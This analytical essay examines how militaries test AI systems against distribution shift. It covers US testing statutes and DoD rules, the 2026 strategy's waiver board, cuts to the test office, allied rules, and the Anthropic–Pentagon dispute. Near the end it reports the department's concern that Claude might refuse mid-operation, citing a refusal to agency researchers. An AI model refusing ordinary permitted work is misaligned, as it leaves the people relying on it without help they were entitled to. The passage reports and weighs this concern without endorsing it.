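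With few trials, a strict pass mark also rejects many good systems. Suppose testers must show, with 80% confidence, that a system is at least 81% reliable, and can run only 50 trials. To pass, the system must succeed in at least 44 of them. A system that is 85% reliable meets the requirement but has only a 36% chance of passing, and one that is 90% reliable has a 77% chance. Lowering the mark would let more good systems through, but also more bad ones. Whether it is worse to reject a good system or accept a bad one depends on the use, so a single mark for sorting images and for selecting targets would be too strict for one or too lenient for the other.

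People who judge each case separately can consider how the system will be used and evidence that does not fit into a score, such as an engineer's explanation of why dust should affect the sensor less than snow. But their decisions are harder to predict and easier to influence, especially when a programme is late and a commander wants the system. Two panels might reach different decisions from the same evidence, and a developer could not easily tell why.

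Some American guidance combines the two approaches. DoD's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, a voluntary resource, marks certain questions as gates that a project team should deal with before moving to the next stage. Teams may have to define the thresholds themselves, because they know the use best. This avoids an arbitrary common standard, but it lets a team choose a threshold it expects to pass.

The timing of that choice therefore matters. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that programme offices keep revising their main measures of performance with testers and operators as ideas about the mission change. Revising them before a test is sensible, but doing so afterwards can become a search for a measure on which the system did well. A programme can guard against that by recording a separate limit for each condition and use before anyone sees the results, and by testing again on new data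 if it changes any of those limits.

Reviewers must still use judgement for conditions that nobody tested and for results close to the limit. If a detector needs 90% in snow and scores 89% on 400 vehicles, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the test has not shown whether the detector's true rate is above or below 90%. A score of 91% would also have been inconclusive. The reviewers could pay for more test images, or restrict the detector to uses for which 85% would be enough.

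## Who decides, and what the rules require

In the United States, several officials share the decision to field a military system. A programme manager runs development and collects the evidence. A milestone decision authority, usually a senior acquisition official, approves each move to the next stage, including production. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, or test director, reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress on whether systems work under combat conditions. Once a unit has the system, its commanders decide where and when to use it.

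The test director can delay a major programme by refusing to approve its test plan, but cannot forbid fielding. The milestone decision authority can withhold a system or restrict its use. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires the department's acquisition chief, when acting as that authority, to consider the test reports, but does not require the chief to follow them. A vehicle detector that failed its trials in snow could therefore still go to units that will fight in snow, if the official in charge had read the results and accepted the risk. A commander could then order units not to use it in snow, but would first need to know about the failure.

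### The operational test statute

Under section 4171 of title 10 of the United States Code, the department's largest programmes cannot go beyond low-rate initial production, the first small batches, until they have completed initial operational testing. The test director must approve the test plan in writing beforehand. Afterwards the director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. The department cannot decide on full production until the Secretary and the defence committees of Congress have the report.

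Under section 139 of the same title, a test must take place in realistic combat conditions to count as an operational test. A programme cannot satisfy section 4171 with computer modelling or simulation alone. But neither section lists the conditions that count as realistic, so the test plan determines whether the detector must be tested with snow, nets or a new camera.

The law requires a test and a report, but the Secretary can proceed once Congress has received the report, even if it is unfavourable.

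Section 4171 also suits aircraft better than software, because its main restriction applies to production. A contractor can copy a finished model onto a thousand drones in an afternoon, and a retrained version does not need a new production decision. The section therefore creates no general duty to retest a model when its developer retrains it or a force uses it somewhere new. Many models also cost too little to count as major programmes.

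### Autonomous weapons and the duty to review them again

Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, applies to the whole department. Its January 2023 version requires testing to show that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as intended in realistic environments, against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. Testers must therefore consider an enemy's efforts to cause distribution shift. A weapon must also stay within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further instructions from its operator.

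A group of senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. An approved weapon may need a new review if its algorithms, mission, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. After the initial operational test, engineers must also run regression tests, which repeat earlier checks, on any changed software to make sure the update has not damaged a safety feature.

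Much depends on how "substantially" is interpreted. If a weapon approved for desert use moves to a snowy theatre, someone has to judge whether the environment differs enough to require a new review, and bring the case forward. A change in enemy camouflage could also require a new review, but the responsible officials may not hear of it for months.

The directive covers weapons, so it does not apply to a detector that only sorts images for analysts, even if one of those images eventually leads to a strike. If the military need is urgent, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the separate legal review.

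The 2023 text may not stay in force for long. A presidential memorandum of early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. That deadline fell in early September. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition determines which systems need a review.

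The department had already changed its targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the same Bloomberg reporting in English, quotes a new chapter on future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This does not contradict the chapter, because the official was describing current systems.

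### The testing rules of December 2024

Instruction 5000.98 covers operational testing of all kinds of system, and Manual 5000.101 adds procedures for AI. Both took effect on 9 December 2024 and bind the department's components, but neither is a statute.

The instruction requires trained operators to use the system, in the form units will receive, across the full range of natural and man-made environments. This includes operationally relevant extremes and the threats expected during the programme's life. No test programme can cover all of that, so the instruction also requires testers to assess the risks and work out a defensible scope. A planner who thought a winter deployment unlikely could use the risk assessment to leave snow out of the detector's tests.

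The instruction also requires testers who want to count data from earlier events to have a formal process for deciding whether the data are good enough. That process must include a review of data that later changes to hardware or software may have affected. If the detector gets a new camera, for example, its earlier results do not automatically count towards the next decision.

The Department of Defense manual sets more requirements for changes after fielding. The programme manager must set criteria that trigger further operational testing. The test strategy must identify the measures that testers will re-evaluate as the system acquires new sensors or data and as threats change. It must also include a plan to monitor changes in design or environment that may require more testing. Test organisations must make it possible to detect data drift in time, and must support monitoring of the fielded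 system, for example with automatic alerts or a way to return to an earlier version.

These duties concern planning, and the manual leaves the content of the plan to each programme. The detector's plan could list "new sensor" and "new vehicle type" as triggers for a new test but omit "first snowfall". The programme would then meet the requirement to set triggers, but its plan would not prompt a new test when winter came.

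The manual's provisions also differ in force. Testers *must* evaluate the model as part of the whole system, including its interaction with users. Tests of the model alone *may* include tracking its performance under adversarial attack or enlarging the independent test set over time. Training and test data *should* be operationally representative. Testers *must* define criteria for judging whether a test was adequate, but the manual gives measures of how closely the test data match the operational environment only as examples, so an evaluator could omit such measures and still comply.

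The manual gives evaluators real power in some respects. The programme manager must ensure that evaluators can see the training data and the model's technical specifications, and the test organisations help write contracts that secure this access.

The test director approves exceptions to the manual for systems on the office's oversight list. The manual does not cover generative AI, so its requirements for independent test data and drift monitoring do not apply to the language models that the department has since made a priority.

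The department's February and September 2025 guidebooks are advisory. A programme manager who ignores a guidebook's method for measuring drift breaks no rule, but the government can bind a contractor to that method by writing it into the contract.

In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found fault with the wider set of testing policies and made 13 recommendations, including involving testers earlier and getting continuing input from users. According to GAO, the department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The department and the services had not yet addressed any of them by August 2026, according to a letter published that month by Senator Warren's office (2026). If so, the department had probably not rewritten the rules of December 2024 in response to the audit.

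### The 2026 strategy and its power to waive

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, issued a new AI strategy. (His department now also calls itself the Department of War.) The memorandum (Department of War, 2026) requires officials to eliminate "blockers" in test and evaluation, as well as in data sharing, security authorisations, contracting and hiring. It creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute and escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution.

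The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board and also oversees developmental testing. The office that checks whether a programme has tested enough therefore also runs the board that can excuse it from a test requirement.

Because the board may waive only non-statutory requirements, some of the rules described above are much better protected than others. The strategy does not list what the board may waive, so the last column of this table is an interpretation of the texts.

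| Requirement | Source | Could the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test before full production of a major programme | Statute | No |
| Test director's report to Congress on that test | Statute | No |
| Testing in extreme natural conditions | Instruction 5000.98 | Apparently, unless the statutory test would no longer be realistic |
| Independent test data that include unfamiliar examples | Manual 5000.101 | Apparently |
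| Detection of data drift after fielding | Manual 5000.101 | Apparently |
| Senior review of an autonomous weapon | Directive 3000.09 | Unclear, because the directive leaves waivers to the Deputy Secretary |

The board could therefore waive most of the rules that deal specifically with distribution shift. Its waivers may also conflict with the manual, which gives the test director the decision on exceptions for systems on the oversight list. The strategy does not say whose decision would prevail. It also does not require the board to publish its waivers, give reasons for them or order a later test to replace the one it waived.

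The strategy also directs the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's work on AI, to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and to make this a primary criterion in buying models. Security checks, integration and testing must all fit within those 30 days. A headquarters that had tested one language model for summarising patrol reports could receive a new version a few weeks later, and the manual would not require it to repeat the test.

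The strategy also requires officials to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free of vendors' usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. A vendor that knows its model performs badly on some task could still warn the department, but would find it harder to forbid the use by contract, so the department would have to impose the limit itself. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) predicts that these terms will create tension with the safety guardrails and acceptable-use policies common in commercial contracts.

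Hegseth's stated reason is that military AI is a race. In the memorandum, he asks the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He adds that the newest models are becoming more robust, and that forces should not have to work with models that are months or years old. In a speech three days later, reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called barriers in testing and contracting "operational risks".

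The strategy still provides for evaluation. It calls for continuous field experiments in which operators try a system and report back within days, and it requires measurement of deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission. Future funding is to depend mainly on usage and mission effect. But crews may use a tool heavily before anyone learns how often it is wrong, and their feedback, like other monitoring in the field, will rarely reveal vehicles the tool missed.

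### Cuts to the operational test office

Seven months before the strategy, Hegseth had reduced the office that would normally check such systems independently. His memorandum of 27 May 2025 cut the test director's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 were filled at the time. These figures come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit of the reorganisation published on 30 June. Numbers later partly recovered.

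| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The rows for May 2025 leave out 37 of the 126 posts. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* describes two units that the office closed, and some of the missing posts may have been in them. One unit dealt with networks, space and missile defence, and the other with strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Work on testing AI would fit naturally in the second. The cyber unit, by contrast, was almost back to its old size by January.

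The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The office removed some programmes because they had completed testing, been cancelled or been merged, and others because it decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about 2.1 to 5.8, then fell to 3.8 when the office regained 15 posts. These ratios are a rough guide, because the posts include administrative staff and exclude military officers. Once a programme leaves the list, the test director no longer has to approve its exceptions to the AI manual.

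Hegseth wrote in his memorandum that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that were not required by statute and slowed the delivery of weapons. He projected savings of $300 million a year. In November 2025 he described the wider policy as accepting more risk in acquisition to reduce risk in operations.

The auditors found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity for oversight, though they acknowledged that some processes had been streamlined. Action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had more programmes to follow, some in unfamiliar fields. They had also lost access to central test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. They thought the loss of expertise made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

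This testimony comes from people whose office had just lost most of its staff, so they would be expected to oppose the cuts. But they are also best placed to know what they no longer have time to check. The audit did not identify any weapon that reached troops with an undetected fault because of the cuts, and it was not specifically about AI.

New systems often go through the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and early fielding. In February 2026 the oversight list included 15 of about 110 such efforts. Action officers worried that the services could choose this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The services would not need a waiver to do so, because the office has no explicit statutory duty to oversee middle-tier programmes.

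Congress has pushed back, so far with limited effect. Section 904 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the test director to carry out the office's legal duties. A statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations act gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but it had not done so by May, according to Defense News. In their August letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts and asked for the analysis behind them.

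The authorisation act for fiscal 2027 could settle some of these questions, including whether to write middle-tier programmes into the office's legal remit. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between Congress and the Pentagon before the bill. Negotiators were still working on the final text when Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. That article covers a dispute over the services' ability to repair their own equipment and does not indicate what the act will do about testing.

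### Missing reports and unfilled posts

By 31 July 2026 the test office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its public website, and readers now need a department-issued card to see them. According to Military Times, an official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities from the reports. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, which campaigns against wasteful spending, found it suspicious that officials had gutted the office before proposing a very large increase in the defence budget.

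The security concern is plausible, because software can piece together scattered facts faster than a human analyst. But many of the reports had been public for years, and an adversary who wanted them has probably kept copies. Removing them does more to protect information not yet published, and makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether a known weakness was fixed. The law that Warren and Norcross cite requires an unclassified version for Congress when the main report is restricted. Military Times goes further, reporting that the office is legally required to post its annual reports online.

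The Responsible AI Division, the office responsible for promoting careful use of AI, is also short of staff. It had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, according to a GAO audit published on 14 October 2026 and reported by Military Times. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished. The working council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and still had no charter setting out its duties.

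Officials told the auditors that they had prioritised other work, such as guidance on generative AI, and were unlikely to fill the posts while their office was being restructured. The department accepted both the audit's new recommendations, to assess and meet the division's staffing needs and to give the council a charter.

The shortage affects binding rules as well as voluntary advice. Manual 5000.101 requires testers to fit their work into the life cycle in the Responsible AI Toolkit, and refers them to the toolkit for details of the department's ethical principles. The January strategy orders the Chief Digital and AI Office to align all existing AI policy guidance with the strategy's directions. The guidance testers use may therefore change while few people are available to explain it.

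### British, European and international rules

The United Kingdom's main text is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Like the American manual, it is an internal directive, not an act of Parliament. It covers AI across defence, from office tools to weapons, and deals with ethics, safety, law and testing together. Senior officers in each part of the ministry are answerable for following it, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. The American rules divide these subjects among several documents and offices, so a British team should find it easier to see who is responsible for a system as a whole.

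NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. The reliability principle calls for explicit, well-defined use cases, with testing and assurance within them throughout a system's life. This is close to the idea of an operating domain, and would count against using a detector in snow after testing it only in summer. But the principles are political commitments, which members carry out through their own national procedures. The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on many civilian systems, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

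The broadest international duty is in Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but carries out legal reviews under its own policy.

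A lawyer conducting an Article 36 review can hardly judge an autonomous weapon without knowing how it performs where commanders expect to use it, although the article long predates machine learning and does not mention test data. A weapon that distinguishes tanks from buses in a desert might be lawful there but unlawful in a snowy town where it cannot tell them apart. The review therefore depends on the same evidence as the fielding decision, and if nobody tested the weapon in snow, both have the same gap.

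The article also leaves open when a modified weapon counts as new. A 2006 guide by the International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review existing weapons again when a modification alters their function. Retraining a model on another type of target seems to qualify, but it is less clear that moving an unchanged weapon to a new climate does. Directive 3000.09 explicitly lists changes in the operating environment among those that can require a new review.

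None of these texts sets a numerical standard for performance under distribution shift. Manual 5000.101 requires measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, but leaves each programme to set the required values. JSP 936, the NATO principles and Article 36 do not specify an error rate either. A limit such as "finds at least 90% of vehicles in snow" exists only if someone writes it into a system's requirements or contract.

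## The argument for withholding and the objections to it

The American rules largely leave it to officials to decide when too little is known about a system to field it. The argument for withholding one has five premises:

1. The system's operational data will differ from its test data in ways that matter.
2. The existing evidence does not bound the system's performance under that difference.
3. The system's errors would cause grave harm.
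4. No restriction or safeguard would reduce that harm enough.
5. The harm outweighs the cost of waiting.

If all five are true, the force should withhold the system until it has the missing evidence.

The argument applies to one system in one use, so it may succeed for an autonomous weapon and fail for software that sorts images. If only the premise about safeguards is false, the force should restrict the system instead of withholding it. The lack of a bound on the error rate does not make harm likely, because a rate that could be anything up to 100% may turn out to be 2%. Anyone who concludes from this uncertainty that the harm outweighs the delay has either estimated a probability or adopted a decision rule that doesn't need one, such as maximin.

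### Whether the difference will matter

Field data differ from test data, but many of the differences are harmless. In the experiments described earlier, one radar network lost only about eight points when the radar band changed, and a flood-mapping model improved slightly when it moved to a new satellite sensor. Supporters of withholding therefore have to do more than say that war is unpredictable. They have to name a change and give a reason to expect more errors from it, as they can when a detector trained on bare ground is about to be sent to a snowy country.

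Some tasks may also leave little room for conditions to change. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described a case on a podcast in which the United States might have 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He considered an autonomous counterattack low-risk because it would happen in space, where "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you".

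Space has no farm trucks or apartment blocks, so many of the errors a vehicle detector can make don't arise there. But the attacker still controls much of what the sensors detect and can add decoys. Deciding that an object is "trying to get you" is also a classification, and it can be wrong, as it was in the Patriot shootdowns.

Hegseth's January speech, reported by Air University, offers another reason for optimism. He said American forces have a unique advantage in data "from two decades of military and intelligence operations", much of it inaccessible outside separate programmes. Opening up this data would fill some gaps in training data. But much of it presumably comes from Iraq and Afghanistan, and Project Maven reportedly did far worse in the Philippines than in Afghanistan.

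### Whether any test can cover war

No test can reproduce all the conditions of war. Soldiers have used every rifle, aircraft and artillery shell in conditions that its testers never tried, so a rule against fielding anything with untested conditions would have kept all of these weapons out of service. Hegseth seems to be objecting to such a rule in a November 2025 speech, transcribed in Rev's *Hegseth at National War College*, where he called an 85% solution in the hands of troops today "infinitely better" than an unachievable 100% solution "endlessly undergoing testing".

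This is a good objection to a demand for complete coverage, but a much weaker one to a demand for evidence about changes that planners already expect. In the earlier calculation, only thirty trials in snow without a failure reduced the guaranteed bound on the overall failure rate from 20.8% to 2.7%. Evaluators can also apply the same demand to conventional weapons without blocking their use. Engineers need fewer test points to support the same claim about an aircraft than about a neural network, because they have a theory of flight.

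The objection does hold for changes that nobody has thought of. No weapon comes with evidence about those, so they justify withholding a particular system only if it is likely to fail worse than the alternatives. Supporters of withholding should therefore say what evidence would end the wait, because an official who never does so has in effect banned the system. The condition should be one that a team can test, such as an error rate below 10% on 400 independent images of vehicles in snow, which the team can collect. Asking for "more testing" is not enough, because a programme can always do more.

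Hegseth's 85% solution referred to commercial products that meet most of the department's requirements and improve later. If a truck has 85% of the range the Army wanted, its drivers know this and can plan fuel stops. But a detector that works in 85% of conditions may fail badly in the rest, and crews can plan around that only if someone has found out which conditions they are. Buying an 85% solution therefore makes sense for a model when testers have identified the conditions in which it fails.

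### Comparison with human error

People also misidentify things in unfamiliar conditions, so a fair evaluation compares a system's errors with those of the people it would assist or replace. If soldiers misidentify 30% of vehicles in snow and a detector misidentifies 35%, withholding the detector reduces the error rate by only five percentage points. If the detector misidentifies 25%, withholding it increases the error rate by five points.

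People may barely be able to do some tasks at all. In Michael's example, an operator "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes" what the interceptor is attacking. Even a mediocre automatic system could be worth having if the missile would otherwise get through.

It is fair to ask how the software compares with human analysts, but there is too little public evidence to answer. The only published figures, from the 2024 evaluations of Maven, show people performing better, but they are two years old, and War on the Rocks points out that no one outside the programme can say whether the gap has since closed or reversed. The figures also don't show how well people perform in snow, which testers could find out fairly cheaply by giving analysts and software the same snowy images.

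Even if people and models have equal error rates, the harm may differ, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistake. Suppose a new decoy has a 10% chance of fooling each of 100 crews, independently. It will fool about ten, and the chance that it fools more than 20 is less than one in a thousand. If the crews instead rely on 100 copies of one model, which see nearly identical images, and the decoy has a 10% chance of fooling the model, the expected number of errors is still ten, but there is a 10% chance that all 100 copies are wrong together. An enemy who discovers such a decoy can build more of them. People are not fully independent either, since those who train together pick up the same habits, as Patriot crews did.

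Software can also increase the number of decisions. According to War on the Rocks, American forces in the opening phase of the 2026 campaign against Iran worked at more than double the tempo of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A force that strikes twice as many targets a day with the same error rate makes twice as many mistakes a day. A supporter of fielding could reply that the force would have struck the same targets later anyway, and that a shorter war may kill fewer people. This is right if the faster strikes replace later ones, but not if planners order extra strikes because they now can.

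### Whether human control is a sufficient safeguard

Another objection is that people remain in charge, so a model's error does harm only if a person also misses it. The US military says humans make the final decisions when it uses AI tools in the Iran conflict, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

How much protection this gives depends partly on how long each person has to decide. War on the Rocks reports three rates for Maven: roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours against Iran, the programme's later claim of 5,000 in a day, and a goal of 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour. The table shows how many people would have to be on duty at any time, assuming one person takes ten minutes to check each decision.

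| Rate | People on duty |
|---|---|
| 1,000 in 24 hours | 7 |
| 5,000 in 24 hours | 35 |
| 1,000 an hour | 167 |

A headquarters could easily find seven people, so the first rate allows careful review. At the third rate, commanders would be tempted to shorten each check. No published figures show how long reviewers actually spent on each target or how many errors they caught.

Reviewers may also accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, language models are likely to make this worse because they produce fluent recommendations with precise coordinates and ranked targets. That is plausible, but the commentary doesn't measure the effect among targeting staff.

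It is also hard to argue that people are too slow or cannot see well enough to do the job without a system, and that human control of the same system will catch its mistakes. If the operator in Michael's example can't identify the missile by eye within 90 seconds, the operator's approval adds little protection.

Limiting where and when a system operates can work better than a rushed human check. Michael's other example was a laser that automatically shoots down drones approaching a base where soldiers are asleep. If the base keeps friendly aircraft and drones out of its airspace, nearly everything the laser hits will be hostile, even if the classifier is poor. This counters the premise that no safeguard is enough. It depends on commanders keeping the airspace closed, which inspectors can check far more easily than they can check a neural network. Michael also said that the military is working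 on procedures that would allow different levels of autonomy according to the risk. Under such procedures, the military could restrict a system's use in some cases and withhold the system in others.

### The cost of waiting

Hegseth has put the case for speed most bluntly. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. He said that taking more calculated risk in how the department builds, buys and maintains systems would get them to the battlefield sooner. In January he extended this argument to testing, saying that barriers in test and evaluation are "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". DefenseScoop quotes him as calling the present situation "a dangerous game with potentially fatal consequences".

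He argues first that troops go without useful equipment while it waits for approval. He also argues that rivals are not waiting. In remarks reported by The Daily Signal, he said that the winner in modern warfare will be "the fastest innovator and iterator", and that the United States has been running "a peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries run an arms race.

A third argument comes from his criticism of the department's old process for approving requirements, which he abolished. He said that approving one document often took more than 300 days, and by then the threat had changed. Test results can go out of date in the same way. If an enemy replaces its camouflage nets every few months, a force that spends a year collecting evidence may end up with results for nets that are no longer in use. This is a strong reason to test quickly and often, but a weaker one to skip testing,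 since the force would then have no evidence of how the system performs against the new nets.

Accepting more acquisition risk to reduce operational risk works best when the acquisition risk is financial. If the department orders parts before a design is final, and the design then changes, it wastes money but may still get equipment to troops sooner. If it fields a model without testing it, the model still has any errors that testing would have found, and soldiers and civilians bear the consequences. Skipping the test therefore lowers operational risk by getting the model to troops sooner but raises it by leaving those errors in place, and Hegseth's formula doesn't show which effect is larger.

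An invented example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a detector would save two lives a month if winter conditions do not harm it. There is a 30% chance that they do, and then it would cost 20 lives, on balance, before the force withdrew it. A test lasting m months would reveal which is the case. Waiting for the result avoids an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6 lives. It costs two lives for each month of testing if the detector is in fact safe, an expected 0.7 × 2m = 1.4m. Waiting is better when

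6 > 1.4m, or m < 4.3

so a two-month test is worth the wait and a six-month test is not. In heavier fighting, where the detector would save ten lives a month, the limit falls to about 26 days. A force at war and a force at peace could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same evidence, and both could be right. (The example assumes that the test is never wrong and that the harm from fielding too early stays the same in heavier fighting. If that harm also rises, the limit moves back up.)

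Making tests shorter can weaken the case for skipping them. CNAS recommends that the department adapt its test-safety rules for systems with no crew on board, because their failure puts fewer lives at risk. It also recommends common, validated simulation tools, so that each programme doesn't have to build its own. Finally, it recommends that operators work with developers from early on, when faults are cheapest to fix.

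Delay also has causes other than testing. War on the Rocks reports that a single authorisation to run a system on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and that an engineer may wait most of a year for a security clearance. If a four-month test can run alongside a 12-month authorisation, waiving the test saves no time. The department missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, even though a board had been set up to remove barriers, but the commentary doesn't explain why. It calls the removal of many barriers "long overdue", so it disagrees with Hegseth only in part. It objects that the Pentagon lacks the staff, computing power, data and evaluation methods to use the freedom it has gained.

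One can also dispute that oversight and speed conflict. If officials can waive a test requirement, someone who understands the system has to judge the risk of each waiver. According to War on the Rocks, the Responsible AI office began building clearer test processes in spring 2026, then lost staff to a buyout programme and an order to return to the office. Waivers granted without such expertise may save weeks at first but cause months of delay later, when a fault turns up in the field.

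War on the Rocks adds that operators learn not to trust a model whose failures no one has mapped, and that systems they don't trust "get bypassed in the field". Maven's first users in Somalia, for example, disconnected it. Patriot's crews, however, trusted their system too much, so poor testing can also lead to misplaced trust instead of slow adoption.

### Learning through use

Another objection to waiting is that the most valuable data come only from use. Hegseth wants the department to buy the 85% solution and "iterate together over time to achieve the 100% solution". Maven's history gives this some support. Its software reportedly improved within days in the 2017 trial, and again in 2022 after companies retrained it on images of Russian tanks in Ukraine. Few developers could have obtained such images before the invasion.

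But a force can collect many of these data without acting on a model's output. It can run the detector on live video and hide its output from crews, who keep working by their existing method. Analysts then label a random sample of the recordings and count the detector's errors. This takes storage, communications and analysts' time, but no one acts on those errors.

A force can't learn from silent running what countermeasures a detector will provoke, because an enemy won't respond to a detector that no one acts on. Nor can it learn how crews behave when alerts appear during a mission. The best way to learn both is to use the detector, and a force could start with uses in which mistakes are reversible, such as choosing which video an analyst watches first.

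Fielding a system also doesn't help improve it unless the lessons reach its developers. Labelled data are scarce in combat, and the law can be an obstacle too. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon often can't train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts with vendors don't give it the right to. Vendors also replace general-purpose models every few months, so by the time a headquarters has learned where one version fails, it may be using another.

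The errors that help developers improve a fielded model can also harm people who gain nothing from the next version, such as a family in a misidentified truck.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, partly over whether language models such as Claude are reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involvement. Anthropic's terms had always barred the department from using Claude for this. In late 2025 the department asked for terms that would allow "all lawful uses". (The other restriction in dispute, on mass surveillance of Americans, raised mainly legal and ethical questions.)

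Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". In an interview broadcast by WBUR (2026), he said AI models have a "basic unpredictability" that researchers have not solved technically. He also wrote in the statement that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department of War on reliability but the department had not accepted. His position is therefore closer to withholding deployment than to a permanent ban.

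Anthropic based its view on Claude's training and testing and on the grave consequences of a mistake, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In an email to the department, Amodei referred to the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But neither his statement nor the court's account of the evidence gives an error rate or describes a test of targeting, so outsiders must rely on the developer's word. The company's warning about its own product is more believable because it put at risk an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million, but the company also benefits from a reputation for caution.

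The department's leaders did not reply that Claude was reliable enough. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February. He added that the department had other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. When he announced the break with Anthropic three days later, he demanded "full, unrestricted access" to its models for every lawful purpose.

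The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* said Anthropic was "probably correct" about the limits of language models in such weapons, and that this was why the Pentagon wasn't planning to use them that way. Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, told Pirate Wires that he considered Anthropic's two concerns "red herrings".

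Michael objected mainly to having to ask Anthropic for exceptions. By his account in SecurityWeek, Anthropic offered one for the hypersonic missile and another for a drone swarm, but he could not predict every use the military might need over the next 20 years. He also told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to go beyond a limit. Anthropic disputes parts of his account of the talks. If the proposal did require such calls, he had good reason to refuse it, because a 90-second engagement leaves no time to make them.

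But if no one can predict how the model will be used, as he points out, no one can test it for those uses yet. Even with contractual permission for "all lawful uses", the department has to find out whether the model works for each use.

The department also had its own concern about reliability, that Claude might refuse to help in the middle of an operation and people might die as a result. The federal appeals court in Washington found this concern reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The California court describes what seems to be the same incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security users. Anthropic worked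 with the agency to resolve the problem.

Testers can measure refusals at the wrong moment as they would any other error. They could put several hundred realistic requests to the exact version of the model that a headquarters will use and count the refusals. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the department more broadly, arguing that there is "operational uncertainty" whenever a vendor of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty comes from the contract, so testing the model would not remove it.

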